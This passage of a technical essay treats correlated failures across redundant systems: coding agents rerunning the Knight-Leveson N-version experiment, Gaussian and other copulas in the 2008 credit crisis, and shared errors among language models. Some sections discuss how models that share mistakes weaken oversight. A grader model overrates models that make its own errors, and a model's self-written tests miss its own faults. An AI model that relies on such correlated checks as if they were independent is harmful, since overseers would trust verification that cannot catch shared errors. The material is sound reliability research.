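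In *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, Littlewood obtained the same result for hardware, where the chance of failure varies with the environment instead of the input. For example, two identical pumps may both be more likely to fail on hot days. If an engineer replaces one with a design that is more likely to fail only on cold days, the two can fail together less often than independent pumps would.

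An engineer can't tell from either result which methods will have different weaknesses. Using a second programming language might make no difference if the geometry is the hard part of the problem.

### The same experiment with coding agents

Writing N versions of a program costs roughly N times as much as writing one, so for decades N-version programming was mostly limited to safety-critical systems. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) points out that language models have made extra versions cheap. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the Knight-Leveson experiment with coding agents in place of students.

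The experiment used 23 language models across five coding tools, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Each model wrote the program once in Python, once in Rust and once in Pascal, for a total of 69 configurations. The agents received the original specification and 15 worked examples. In 12 configurations the agent never delivered the required program, in 5 the program crashed immediately, and in 4 it gave a wrong answer on at least one of the 200 acceptance tests. The remaining 48 versions were then tested on a million random inputs.

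The table compares the two experiments. Figures below the second row are per million inputs. In the student column, the figures for independent versions are calculated from Knight and Leveson's published failure rates.

| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Versions tested | 27 | 48 |
| Versions that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Failures of the worst version | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Inputs on which two or more versions failed | 1,255 | 429 |
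| The same, if failures were independent | about 127 | 115.36 |
| Average failures of one version | about 700 | 387.44 |
| Average failures of a vote of three | about 40 | 130.99 |
| Vote of three, if versions were equal and independent | about 1.5 | about 0.45 |

The typical agent wrote a better program than the typical student, but voting helped the agents' programs much less. Majority voting among three versions cut the average number of failures to about a seventeenth for the students' programs, but only to about a third for the agents'. If three versions each failed 387.44 times in a million, independently of one another, the majority would be wrong about 0.45 times in a million. The agents' actual average was roughly 290 times as high.

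The agents' joint failure count was 3.7 times the number expected by chance, against about ten times for the students, but this difference alone does not show that the agents' failures were closer to independent. An input is counted once whether two versions fail on it or twenty. When Ron and colleagues analysed the Python, Rust and Pascal versions separately, they found 419 joint failures in each group.

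These numbers would fit if 18 of the 48 versions all failed on the same 419 inputs. There are 17,296 ways to choose three versions from 48, and 5,406 of these triples contain at least two of the 18. If each of those triples fails 419 times and no other triple fails, the average is 130.96 failures per triple, almost exactly the reported 130.99. A vote of three would nearly always be either perfect or wrong on all 419 inputs. Ron and colleagues found no failures in 11,844 triples (68%), compared with 56% of single versions.

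Much of the improvement in the average comes from a single bad version. It accounts for more than half of all the failures, and two good versions will usually outvote it. Without it, single versions would average about 173 failures in a million and, by the same reasoning, votes of three would average about 123. Ron and colleagues call their results the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. The results are good evidence that voting protects against an unusually bad version, but voting gave much less protection against the mistake that many versions shared.

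Fewer than half of the versions make this mistake, so a majority vote among enough versions would correct it. A vote of all 48 would be right on the 419 inputs, because the 30 correct versions would outvote the other 18. Votes among nine versions would still be wrong on about a fifth of these inputs on average.

### The fault that kept recurring

Many versions shared the mistake of calculating the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them, which can be far smaller. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5 centred at (5, 0), but the circle that passes through all three has a radius of 13. If the specification requires a check of whether the points fit inside a circle of radius 8, the correct result is yes, but the faulty versions return no.

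This error affected 2 of the 15 conditions, both of which use the smallest circle. Two other conditions, which involve angles, exposed an ambiguity in the specification. Programs could calculate an angle in two ways that are equivalent in exact arithmetic but sometimes give different answers when the computer compares rounded numbers. The other recurring faults were ordinary mistakes, such as measuring the distance to a line segment when the condition required the distance to an infinite line.

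Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. But the circle error, as they describe it, seems to be a mistake in geometry, because the condition is clear about what has to fit inside the circle. Knight and Leveson also ruled out ambiguity as the cause of the students' shared faults, because an earlier experiment had helped them correct the specification. A clearer specification would probably remove the disagreement about angles, but an agent could still choose the wrong circle.

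Changing the programming language did little to separate the failures. Among pairs of versions in different languages where both failed at least once, 81 of 146 (55%) failed on exactly the same inputs. Changing the agent helped slightly. Among all pairs where both versions failed at least once, the failures matched exactly in 87 of 158 pairs from different agents (55%) and 34 of 52 from the same agent (65%). These percentages exclude every pair with a flawless version, and the number of flawless versions depended heavily on the agent. All 11 accepted Codex versions were flawless, while every other agent produced at least one version that failed.

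The experiment cannot separate the effect of the model from that of the agent, because each agent ran its own set of models. It also produced only one program per configuration, so a configuration that avoided the circle error once might make that error on another attempt. The result comes from a preprint and covers only one specification. That specification has been public since the 1980s, and solutions to it may have been in the models' training data.

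### Two wider studies of generated programs

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, a July 2026 preprint by Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, covers many more problems: it tests programs written by twelve models in five languages on 224 programming contest problems. Contest problems have precise specifications with one correct behaviour, so ambiguity is a less likely explanation for shared failures.

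For each pair of programs, the researchers compared the number of tests that both failed with the number expected by chance. If two programs each fail 10 of 100 tests, they should share about one failure by chance. Programs by different models shared fewer failures than programs by the same model, but still far more than expected. This comparison treats all tests as equally hard, so the effect that Eckhardt and Lee described counts as dependence. To limit this, Nogueira and colleagues analysed ordinary tests and edge cases separately.

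They then compared the improvement from voting with the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem. Single programs were correct 88% of the time on average, and votes of five were correct 91% of the time. This gain was 44% of what independent failures would have allowed, which implies that votes of five independent versions would have been correct roughly 95% of the time. The share was 43% for votes of three, and it fell below 30% when all the versions came from one model.

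The choice of model mattered much more than the language or the wording of the prompt. Nogueira and colleagues also read some of the faulty programs and found that those with different patterns of failure often contained the same fault. Similarly, four students in Knight and Leveson's experiment made the same cosine error, but their programs rarely failed together.

In another preprint from the same month, Almeida and colleagues studied pairs of programs instead of votes. They asked 14 models for up to 2,000 programs each on three small mathematical tasks, and compared these with programs that people had submitted to an online contest site before language models were common. A pair failed only if both programs failed the same test. To measure the benefit of the second program, they divided the average failure rate of single programs by that of pairs. In the earlier example, where 1% of inputs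 defeat half of all versions, this ratio is 0.005/0.0025 = 2, whereas independent failures would give 200.

One study found that pairs of generated programs can be more reliable than single programs, especially when the two come from different sources. The size of the benefit depended on the task, the programming language and the generation settings. The benefit may be smaller in practice, because the study counted a pair as successful whenever either program was right. This measure suits a reactor's shutdown system, where either program can order a shutdown and the main danger is that neither does. But if two programs print different numbers, someone still has to work out which is correct.

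### Tests written by the model that wrote the code

Developers often ask a coding agent to write the tests as well as the program. An agent that uses the wrong circle in the program may also use it to work out the expected answers, and the faulty program will then pass. In their reply to the critics, Knight and Leveson suggested that human testers, too, may make the same mistakes as programmers. They described a study by Shimeall and Leveson of eight program versions, in which even extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that made versions fail together.

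Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, extends Littlewood and Miller's formula to this situation. Let b(x) be the chance that the model introduces a fault on task x, and t(x) the chance that its tests miss the fault if it is there. If the two are independent on any given task, the chance that a fault escapes is

P(escape) = E[b] E[t] + Cov(b, t).

The covariance is positive if the tests tend to be weakest on the tasks where the model makes most of its mistakes. To measure this, Ghanem proposes comparing how often the tests miss the model's own faults with how often they miss faults planted by someone else. Suppose a model puts a fault in 5% of its programs, and its tests miss 10% of planted faults but 40% of its own. Then 2% of its programs contain a fault that the tests miss, four times the 0.5% that a developer would expect from the planted faults.

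Those percentages are invented. Ghanem hypothesizes more broadly that models from one source fail together when they build, defend and attack software, but presents this as something nobody has measured directly. The experiments with generated programs make it plausible, since different models often made the same mistakes even when they worked separately.

Comparing two versions with each other is not a reliable substitute for good tests. Knight and Leveson noted in 1986 that some engineers already did this to avoid working out the correct answers by hand. If 18 of the 48 agent versions share the circle error, both versions would have it in about one pair in seven. Those versions would probably agree on the wrong answer, so comparing them would miss the error.

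Ghanem argues that conventional analysis tools and formal proofs can provide independent checks for the kinds of fault they cover. A simple test can do the same for the circle error. The tester places three random points inside a circle of the required radius and checks that the program reports that they fit. The correct answer is known in advance, so neither the tester nor the model has to calculate the smallest circle. This test cannot detect a wrong radius in the specification, and Ghanem leaves that kind of error to the people who decide what the program is for.

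## The Gaussian copula in credit markets

A bank with hundreds of borrowers can estimate each borrower's probability of default from past records or the price of the borrower's bonds. Mass defaults are too rare for the bank to estimate their probability the same way. From about 2000, the finance industry estimated it with a Gaussian copula, a formula that turns separate default probabilities and a correlation into the probability of any combination of defaults. After the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, some journalists blamed the formula for the losses, including Salmon (2009), whose Wired article *Recipe for Disaster* called it "the formula that killed Wall Street".

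### Pools of loans, sold in layers

The best-known use of the formula was to value collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). To make one, a bank pools loans or bonds and sells claims on the repayments in layers called tranches. *The Devil Is in the Tails* (Donnelly and Embrechts, 2010) describes a typical division. The equity tranche, 5% of the pool, takes the first losses, and the mezzanine tranche, 15% of the pool, takes the next. The senior tranche, the remaining 80%, loses nothing until a fifth of the pool has defaulted, assuming lenders recover nothing from defaulted loans.

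The equity tranche resembles a series system, because a single default harms it, while the senior tranche resembles a redundant system, because only many defaults can harm it. Correlation between defaults therefore helps investors in the equity tranche and hurts those in the senior tranche.

Donnelly and Embrechts illustrate this with a pool of 125 bonds, in which the equity tranche covers the first three defaults, the mezzanine tranche the next three and the senior tranche the three after that. As the correlation rises, the equity tranche's expected loss decreases and the senior tranche's increases. The mezzanine tranche's expected loss increases if each bond has a 1% chance of default, but decreases if each has a 4% chance. An investor who underestimates the correlation could therefore pay too much or too little for the mezzanine tranche.

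### Sklar's theorem and Li's model

In *On Default Correlation*, David Li of the RiskMetrics Group, a company that analysed financial risk, modelled how long each borrower would survive before defaulting (Li, 2000). Others had measured the correlation between defaults within a fixed period, usually a year, but this correlation changes with the length of the period. Li gave the example of a married couple who are both 50. We would learn very little about how their lifespans are related from whether each dies within the next year.

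Li derived a distribution of survival times for each borrower from market prices, and then had to join these marginal distributions into one. Many joint distributions have the same marginals, so he needed a way to choose. He used a theorem that Abe Sklar published in 1959. Let Gᵢ(x) be the probability that the quantity Xᵢ is at most x, and let H be the joint distribution function of X₁ to X_d. Sklar's theorem states that there is always a copula C for which

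H(x₁, …, x_d) = C(G₁(x₁), …, G_d(x_d)).

If the marginal distributions are continuous, the copula is unique. Conversely, combining any copula with any marginals gives a valid joint distribution. The copula is a joint distribution of variables that are each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. These variables are the percentiles of the original quantities, so the copula contains all the information about dependence and none about the marginals. The simplest example is C(u, v) = uv, the copula of two independent variables.

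A Gaussian copula takes its dependence from the multivariate normal distribution. For two borrowers it is

C(u, v) = Φ₂(Φ⁻¹(u), Φ⁻¹(v); ρ).

Here Φ is the distribution function of a standard normal variable (unrelated to the correlation φ), and Φ₂ is the joint distribution function of two such variables with correlation ρ. The inverse Φ⁻¹ turns each default probability into a threshold on a bell curve, and Φ₂ gives the chance that both variables fall below their thresholds. Li showed that CreditMetrics, an existing method for calculating joint defaults, already did this without using the term copula.

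In one of his examples, a contract pays one dollar at the first default among five borrowers if that default happens within two years. Each borrower defaults at a rate of 10% a year, and the interest rate is also 10%. The contract is worth 58 cents if the defaults are independent and 16 cents if they are perfectly correlated. The five borrowers form a series system, so correlation makes it less likely that any of them defaults within the two years.

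### One shared factor

In practice, analysts usually gave every pair of borrowers the same correlation. In the one-factor model, each borrower has a hidden score, which represents the value of the company's assets:

Zᵢ = √ρ M + √(1 − ρ) εᵢ.

M is a factor that affects all borrowers, such as the state of the economy, and εᵢ affects only borrower i. M and the εᵢ are independent standard normal variables, so each score is also standard normal and every pair of scores has correlation ρ. A borrower defaults if its score falls below a threshold c. If the default probability is p, then c = Φ⁻¹(p).

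For a given value of M, only the individual factors vary, so the defaults are independent. Each has the probability

θ(M) = Φ[(c − √ρ M) / √(1 − ρ)].

The probability that k particular borrowers all default is the average of θ(M)ᵏ over M. Eckhardt and Lee's theory of program versions has the same form, with the difficulty of the input in place of the economy. Their theory allows θ to have any distribution, whereas in the one-factor model p and ρ determine that distribution. For a given p, a single correlation therefore determines both the chance that two borrowers default together and the chance that a hundred do.

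For example, suppose a very large pool contains equal loans that each have a 5% chance of default, and ρ is 0.1. Individual luck averages out, so the share of loans that default is θ(M). This share exceeds 20% only if M is below about −2.68. The probability of that is 0.37%, so the senior tranche looks very safe.

The correlation ρ applies to the hidden scores and is larger than the correlation φ between the defaults themselves. If two borrowers each default with probability 1% and ρ is 0.5, φ is 0.12. For the two refund agents, which each fail 1% of the time and have a φ of 0.3, ρ would have to be about 0.74.

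### Tail dependence

Tail dependence is the limiting probability that one variable is extreme given that another is. For failures that occur when scores are low, it is the limit of C(u, u)/u as u approaches zero. A value of 0.25 means that as failures become rarer, the probability that the second component fails when the first does approaches one quarter.

For a Gaussian copula, the limit is zero unless ρ is exactly 1. Suppose the first score is k standard deviations below its average. The second score is then centred on −ρk with a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ²). To reach −k as well, it has to fall by another (1 − ρ)k, which in its own standard deviations is

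k √[(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)].

This distance grows with k, so the chance that the second score covers it shrinks towards zero. Donnelly and Embrechts credit the first proof, from 1960, to Masaaki Sibuya.

The Student t copula avoids this limit. It takes a set of normal scores and divides all of them by the same random quantity, which is occasionally close to zero and then makes every score large at once. Its degrees of freedom, ν, determine how often this happens, and the effect is stronger when ν is small. The tail dependence is

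2 T(−√[(ν + 1)(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)]),

where T is the distribution function of a Student t variable with ν + 1 degrees of freedom. With ρ = 0.5 and ν = 4, this is 2T(−1.29), or about 0.25. Even with ρ = 0 it is about 0.08, because uncorrelated scores still share the divisor.

The Clayton copula has a simpler formula:

C(u, v) = (u⁻ᵏ + v⁻ᵏ − 1)^(−1/k), with k > 0.

The parameter k sets the strength of the dependence. The tail dependence is 2^(−1/k) for low scores and zero for high ones, which suits components that fail together more than they excel together.

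The table compares the three copulas. The Gaussian and t copulas both have ρ = 0.5, and the t copula has four degrees of freedom. The Clayton copula has k = 1, which gives it the same rank correlation as the other two. (Rank correlation measures how consistently two quantities rise and fall together, regardless of their marginal distributions.)

| Each component fails | Both fail: independent | Gaussian | Student t | Clayton |
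|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.25% | 1.22% | 1.69% | 2.56% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.129% | 0.288% | 0.503% |
| 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0.0054% | 0.0263% | 0.0500% |

With the same marginals and correlation, the t copula produces joint failures 1.4 times as often as the Gaussian copula at a failure rate of 5%, and almost five times as often at 0.1%. Even at 0.1%, the joint failure rate under the Gaussian copula is 54 times what it would be if failures were independent. The Gaussian copula's tail dependence is zero only in the limit as the failure rate approaches zero, and real components can be far from that limit.

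Checking that a model reproduces the right correlations will not detect this difference. *When Marginals Match but Structure Fails* (Riasat, 2026) examines the same problem in AI models that generate synthetic data. Riasat proposes comparing the covariances of real and synthetic data, but acknowledges that this comparison cannot detect a mismatch between a Gaussian and a t copula, even though the mismatch causes severe errors in the probability of joint extremes.

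### Yes-or-no failures

Most tests of AI agents record only whether each agent succeeded. Sklar's theorem is much less informative for these pass/fail results than for survival times, because it guarantees a unique copula only when the marginals are continuous. For two components with failure rates p₁ and p₂, the data determine only one value of the copula, C(p₁, p₂), which is the joint failure rate. Gaussian, t and Clayton copulas can all match this rate exactly, so the choice between them makes no difference for the pair tested.

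The choice of copula matters when the fitted copula is used to predict rarer failures, or failures of three or more components. The next table shows all three copulas fitted to the two refund agents, which each fail on 1% of cases and fail together on 0.31%. Matching these rates requires a ρ of 0.74 for the Gaussian copula, a ρ of 0.53 for the t copula with four degrees of freedom, and a k of 0.55 for the Clayton copula.

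| | Gaussian | Student t | Clayton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both fail, at 1% each (fitted) | 0.31% | 0.31% | 0.31% |
| Both fail, at 0.1% each | 0.020% | 0.028% | 0.029% |
| All ten of ten fail, at 1% each | 0.029% | 0.024% | 0.018% |

If the developer improves both agents until each fails on 0.1% of cases, and the copula stays the same, the Gaussian gives the lowest estimate of joint failures. But for ten agents that each fail on 1% of cases, it gives the highest. So a Gaussian copula doesn't always understate the risk of joint failure. It does when it is fitted to data at a less extreme level and then used to estimate rarer events, or when it has the same ρ as the t copula.

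The three estimates for ten agents are also closer together than the two in the nuclear section, where the common shock gave 0.30% and the mix of hard and easy cases gave 0.00002%. Those two models have copulas too, so these three families cover only a small part of the possible range.

### Different correlations for different tranches

Investors could check the one-factor model against market prices. If it described a pool correctly, a single ρ would reproduce the price of every tranche. Analysts calculated the ρ that matched each tranche's price, which they called the implied correlation, and found that it differed between tranches. According to Donnelly and Embrechts, for some tranches no value of ρ gave the market price.

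In *‘A device for being able to book P&L’*, a sociological study of how banks used the model, MacKenzie and Spears (2014) report that the most senior tranches always needed a higher correlation than the mezzanine ones to match market prices. Investors were charging more to cover mass defaults than the model predicted from the mezzanine correlation. Tail dependence would have this effect, but so would investors' reluctance to buy tranches that paid so little. One interviewee explained that a very safe tranche might deserve only 0.03% above the benchmark interest rate, and that nobody would read the prospectus and hire a lawyer for that. The mismatch showed that the model didn't fit the prices, but it was weaker evidence about how companies default.

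In May 2005 the mismatch cost investors money. Some hedge funds had taken on the risk of equity tranches and used the model to calculate how large an offsetting position they needed in mezzanine tranches. On 5 May, the credit ratings of General Motors and Ford were unexpectedly cut. The mezzanine tranches then moved in the opposite direction from what the funds expected, so the offsetting positions added to their losses. The Wall Street Journal described the model's limitations on its front page, two years before the larger crisis.

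### The losses of 2007 and 2008

Many CDOs contained subprime mortgages, which are home loans to people with weak credit. Defaults on these loans rose in early 2007, and the value of the CDOs fell. Banks and insurers held large amounts of the senior tranches because they thought these were almost free of risk.

The insurer AIG came close to bankruptcy. A subsidiary with about 400 employees had sold credit default swaps, contracts that compensate the buyer if a loan or bond defaults. At the end of 2007, these covered $527 billion of assets. About $78 billion of these assets were CDOs backed by several kinds of loan, often including subprime mortgages. As the CDOs lost value, the contracts required AIG to post cash or securities as collateral. By the end of September 2008, it had posted $32.8 billion, 96% of it for the swaps on those CDOs. By then, the Federal Reserve had agreed to lend AIG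 up to $85 billion.

The tranches had not defaulted. Donnelly and Embrechts cite AIG's main regulator, which reported in March 2009 that the company had suffered no credit losses on its swaps for the most senior CDO tranches. AIG ran short of cash because market values fell, and until 2007 it had not modelled the risk of having to post collateral. A more accurate formula for joint defaults would not have measured that risk.

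### How much of the blame belongs to the formula

Critics of the Gaussian copula are partly right. The three largest rating agencies had all adopted it by the end of 2004, and it gives low probabilities for the mass defaults that harm senior tranches. Donnelly and Embrechts defend mathematicians against the charge that they caused the crisis, but they also call the model too simple. They argue that many companies would have avoided top-rated senior tranches if they had tested the prices with a t, Clayton or similar copula.

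Wrong inputs could do as much damage as the wrong copula. The table below shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time for the very large pool of loans.

| Assumptions | Chance that over 20% of the loans default |
|---|---|
| Gaussian copula, 5% default rate, ρ = 0.1 | 0.37% |
| The same, with a t copula (four degrees of freedom) | 5.4% |
| The same as the first row, with ρ = 0.3 | 4.3% |
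| The same as the first row, with a 10% default rate | 6.3% |

Switching to a t copula makes large losses about 14 times as likely, but doubling the default rate makes them about 17 times as likely. Banks had reason to doubt the default rate they were using. Lending standards had fallen, and Donnelly and Embrechts describe the analysis of the American housing market as totally inadequate, since many people believed that house prices could only rise. InsuranceNewsNet's *Over-Reliance On Models One Lesson Of Subprime Crisis* (2008) reports that a panel of actuaries at the 2008 meeting of the Casualty Actuarial Society likewise blamed a failure to question basic assumptions and too much reliance on models.

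Incentives made those assumptions worse. Banks that sold their mortgages on had little reason to check whether borrowers could repay unless they kept the riskiest part of the pool, and some did not keep it. The rating agencies advised customers on how to structure CDOs and then rated the same products. According to a regulator's review cited by Donnelly and Embrechts, few firms used any valuation model for their exposure to the most senior subprime tranches before the third quarter of 2007. Firms that used no model for these holdings could hardly have been misled by running a Gaussian copula on them, though they may have trusted ratings that relied on one.

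In a 1998 report on the dangers of relying on linear correlation, Paul Embrechts, Alexander McNeil and Daniel Straumann had already pointed out that the Gaussian copula has no tail dependence. Embrechts repeated the point in a talk in New York in March 1999, and Li told him during the coffee break that he wanted to apply copulas to CDOs. In his paper, published the following year, Li presented the Gaussian copula as one of several options. Another was a mixture in which both borrowers share the same fate with a fixed probability and are otherwise independent. The mixture's tail dependence equals that probability.

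MacKenzie and Spears found that the people who built and used the models knew about their flaws. Eight of their interviews with modellers took place before the crisis. Four of the five modellers who gave an opinion of the Gaussian copula in these interviews were critical, including two who had made important contributions to it. The fifth defended its convenience but was already trying out a t copula. The sample is small, and the losses of 2005 may have affected what the modellers said, but their views can't be hindsight about 2008.

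Banks kept the model because changing it would have caused problems for their employees. Traders could claim the expected profit from a deal on the day it was made, which affected their bonuses, but only if the bank's accountants accepted the valuation. Accountants tended to prefer a model that other banks also used. Risk controllers did their own calculations of how large a trader's offsetting positions should be, so a trader who used a better model could appear reckless. MacKenzie and Spears report that alternatives existed by the late 2000s, but only one bank in their study had switched to the one they describe.

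The evidence therefore supports a narrower criticism than Salmon's headline. The formula made it easy to produce a low estimate of the risk of senior tranches, and a copula with tail dependence would have given a higher one. But with the default rates banks assumed, even a much better copula could have understated the risk, and AIG's cash shortage came from a risk the formula did not cover. Salmon also reports that people largely ignored warnings about the model because it was making them so much money.

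### When engineers can ignore dependence

In structural engineering, assuming that failures are independent often does little harm. A bridge or an aircraft frame is usually a series system, which counts as failed if any important part fails. *The effect of ignoring dependence between failure modes on evaluating system reliability* (Park, Kim and Haftka, 2015) examines how much this assumption distorts reliability estimates. For two ways of failing, each with probability p, the system's failure probability is 2p minus the probability that both happen. The probability that both happen is small if failures are rare and have no strong tail dependence.

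For example, suppose a system fails if either of two failures happens, each has a probability of one in 100,000, and they are linked by a Gaussian copula with a correlation of 0.8. When one happens, the other also happens about 14% of the time. Assuming independence then overstates the system's failure probability by only about 7%. Park and colleagues also designed a truss, a frame of ten connected bars, to fail with a probability of one in ten million. Although failures of five bars were strongly correlated, ignoring the correlation changed the calculated failure probability by 5% and added less than 0.1% to the weight of the best design. Uncertainty about the strength of the material can easily cause a larger error.

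With the same numbers, both components of a redundant pair would fail together about 1.4 times in a million. Assuming independence would give once in ten billion, which understates the risk by a factor of 14,000.

Strong tail dependence also makes it much less safe to ignore dependence in series systems. An earlier version of the study, Park, Kim and Haftka's *The Effect of Ignoring Dependence between Failure Modes on Evaluating Structural Reliability* (2013), compared four copulas. With two equally likely ways of failing and correlations between 0.7 and 0.9, the error from ignoring dependence fell below 10% for the Gaussian, Gumbel and Frank copulas as failures became rarer, but never for the Clayton copula. The Gumbel copula also has tail dependence, but only for high scores, and a structure in this study fails when its scores are low. An engineer who picks a copula for its tail dependence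 therefore has to check that the dependence is in the tail where failures occur.

Even with a Clayton copula, assuming independence overestimates the failure rate of a series system, so the error is on the safe side. Two components in series fail at least as often as either one alone, so when both have the same failure rate, the estimate is at most twice the true rate. The error is larger than in the truss because AI agents usually fail far more often than bridges. For the two refund agents in series, the overestimate is about 18%.

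### Copulas for AI risk

SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, now recommends copulas among other techniques. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, a review of methods from other industries, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) list copulas alongside expert judgement, computer simulation and networks of conditional probabilities. They argue that published estimates of AI risk tend to neglect dependence between events, and they call for better ways to model dependence and extreme risks. Their recommendation is based on an analogy with industries such as nuclear power and finance, not on a test of copulas on AI failures.

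Such a test needs more than pass-or-fail results for pairs of agents. Park and colleagues estimate that measuring tail dependence directly and accurately takes more than 1,000 samples, and a developer may not have that many scored tasks that resemble real use. Researchers have fitted copulas to the errors of 67 language models, as the next section explains. Insurers can also put bounds on total losses without choosing a copula.

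Donnelly and Embrechts advise using several models, including some that allow for joint extremes. A developer who followed this advice for the improved refund agents would report a joint failure rate of between 0.020% and 0.029%, and state that this range assumes the improvement left the copula unchanged. To reduce each agent's failure rate to 0.1%, the developer must have fixed most of the mistakes that the agents shared. But if the developer also fixed nearly all the mistakes that only one agent made, almost every remaining failure would be shared, and the true joint rate could be close to 0.1%.

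## Sixty-seven language models on the same questions

Hundreds of language models have answered the same test questions, so researchers can count how often the models fail together and check whether a copula predicts that frequency. Banks could not do this for mass defaults because they were too rare.

### Agreement on wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer. It uses the recorded answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face. For each pair of models, it considers only the questions that both got wrong. Each Helm question has three wrong options, so two models choosing among these at random would agree on a third of the questions they both got wrong. The average pair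 agreed on 60% of them. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

A shared origin explains some of this agreement. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher when two models came from the same company and 7.6 points higher when they had the same base architecture, other things being equal. On Helm, a shared company added only 2.2 points, while agreement rose by about 5.5 points when one model in a pair was a standard deviation more accurate than average. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues know of no public connection between the two.

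This measure shows whether comparing two models' answers would expose an error. Redundancy depends on how often both models are wrong, which the measure doesn't show. Two models that fail only on the same one question in a thousand, with the same wrong answer, have an agreement rate of 100%.

An older measure, error consistency, counts the questions on which two models are both right or both wrong, and compares that share with chance:

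(observed share − expected share) / (1 − expected share).

Two independent models that are each 90% accurate are both right or both wrong on 82% of questions. If the observed share is 91%, their error consistency is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5. When both models have the same failure rate, error consistency equals the correlation φ between their failures. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) refined error consistency into CAPA, a measure that treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model gives to each option.

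Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues found the same trend, so the evidence for it is fairly good, but neither team established the cause. Goel and colleagues found that similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions and concluded from this preliminary check that difficulty does not explain the trend.

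Both teams also showed that when one model grades others, shared mistakes lead it to overrate models less accurate than itself. The grader accepts a wrong answer if it would have made the same mistake.

Kim and colleagues came closest to measuring a joint tail when they simulated hiring. Up to 20 firms each used a randomly chosen language model to rank real CVs for the same job, and each interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, independent rankings would leave 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, of applicants without an interview. In the simulation, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, and some firms used the same model, so the 20% is not a rate of joint error.

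### A copula for choosing models

Suppose a company has twelve models but can afford to ask only five of them each question. The five most accurate may be a poor choice if they make the same mistakes. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu studied this problem in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026), using 4,183 medical exam questions. They turned each into two true-or-false questions, one about the correct answer and one about a wrong answer.

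Turkmen and colleagues fitted a Gaussian copula to the models' errors. For each pair of models, they found the correlation ρ between the hidden scores that reproduced how often both models erred. The correlation averaged 0.55. It was about 0.7 to 0.8 within one developer's family of models and 0.4 to 0.5 between families. They then generated artificial errors from the copula and counted how many models failed on each question. The counts closely matched the real ones, and questions on which nine or more models failed were similarly rare. They concluded that the Gaussian copula suits errors of this kind.

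Under this copula, adding models stops helping at some point. If each model errs with probability p, below one half, and every pair of scores has correlation ρ, the best way of combining infinitely many models still errs with probability

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ).

For p = 20% and ρ = 0.55, that probability is 12.8%. As in the very large pool of loans, individual luck averages out, so the majority is wrong whenever the shared factor is bad enough.

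To choose a group, Turkmen and colleagues start with the most accurate model and repeatedly add the one whose answers would give the most information about the correct answers, given those of the models already chosen. Five models chosen this way were wrong on 16.3% of questions, against 17.0% for the five most accurate. The best single model was wrong on 16.9% in one of the runs, so the improvement was small. The method uses observed answer frequencies, not the copula, so this result doesn't test whether the copula is right.

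### A ceiling on routers and votes

The 12.8% floor holds only if the assumed copula is correct. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) gives a limit that holds for any kind of dependence. It covers every system that returns an answer from one of its models, including votes, routers, which pick one model for each question, and cascades, which try a cheap model first and use an expensive one if the cheap model's confidence seems low.

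The all-wrong rate is the share of questions on which every model in the pool is wrong. (Chen's symbol for it is β, but it has nothing to do with the beta factor.) Let W be the event that every model is wrong. When W happens, the system has only wrong answers to choose from, so the answer it returns is wrong. It can be right only when W does not happen, and therefore

P(system is right) ≤ 1 − P(W).

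A perfect router, which finds a correct answer whenever a model has given one, reaches this limit. The best single model is wrong whenever W happens and on some other questions too, so the most that any router or vote can add to its accuracy is

P(best model is wrong) − P(W).

The proof does not cover a system that writes a new answer, for example by combining correct steps from several flawed solutions.

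### What pairs of models leave out

Developers usually measure the correlation between pairs of models, but Chen proves that these correlations do not determine the all-wrong rate. Suppose three models each fail on 5% of questions and every pair fails together on 2%, which makes φ about 0.37. All three can't fail together more often than two of them do, so the all-wrong rate is at most 2%, but it can be as low as zero. The table gives the share of questions in each category at the two extremes.

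| | All-wrong rate of zero | All-wrong rate of 2% |
|---|---|---|
| No model fails | 91% | 89% |
| Exactly one fails | 3% | 9% |
| Exactly two fail | 6% | 0% |
| All three fail | 0% | 2% |
| A perfect router fails | 0% | 2% |
| A majority vote fails | 6% | 2% |

In both columns, each model fails on 5% of questions and both models in each pair fail together on 2%. The all-wrong rate could also take any value between the two extremes, because the questions could be a mixture of both kinds. A Gaussian copula fitted to these pairs would give an all-wrong rate of about 1.2%, and no amount of data on pairs could show that this estimate was wrong.

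A majority vote can do badly even when the all-wrong rate is low. In the left-hand column, a perfect router never fails, but the majority is wrong on 6% of questions, a higher error rate than any single model's. The all-wrong rate is what an engineer needs when building a router, but one planning a vote needs to know how often the majority is wrong.

### A small common shock

Suppose that 1% of questions defeat every model, and that on the rest each model errs independently 4% of the time. Each model's failure rate is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.04 = 4.96%. Two models fail together on 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.04² = 1.16% of questions, so

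φ = (0.01158 − 0.0496²) / (0.0496 × 0.9504) ≈ 0.19.

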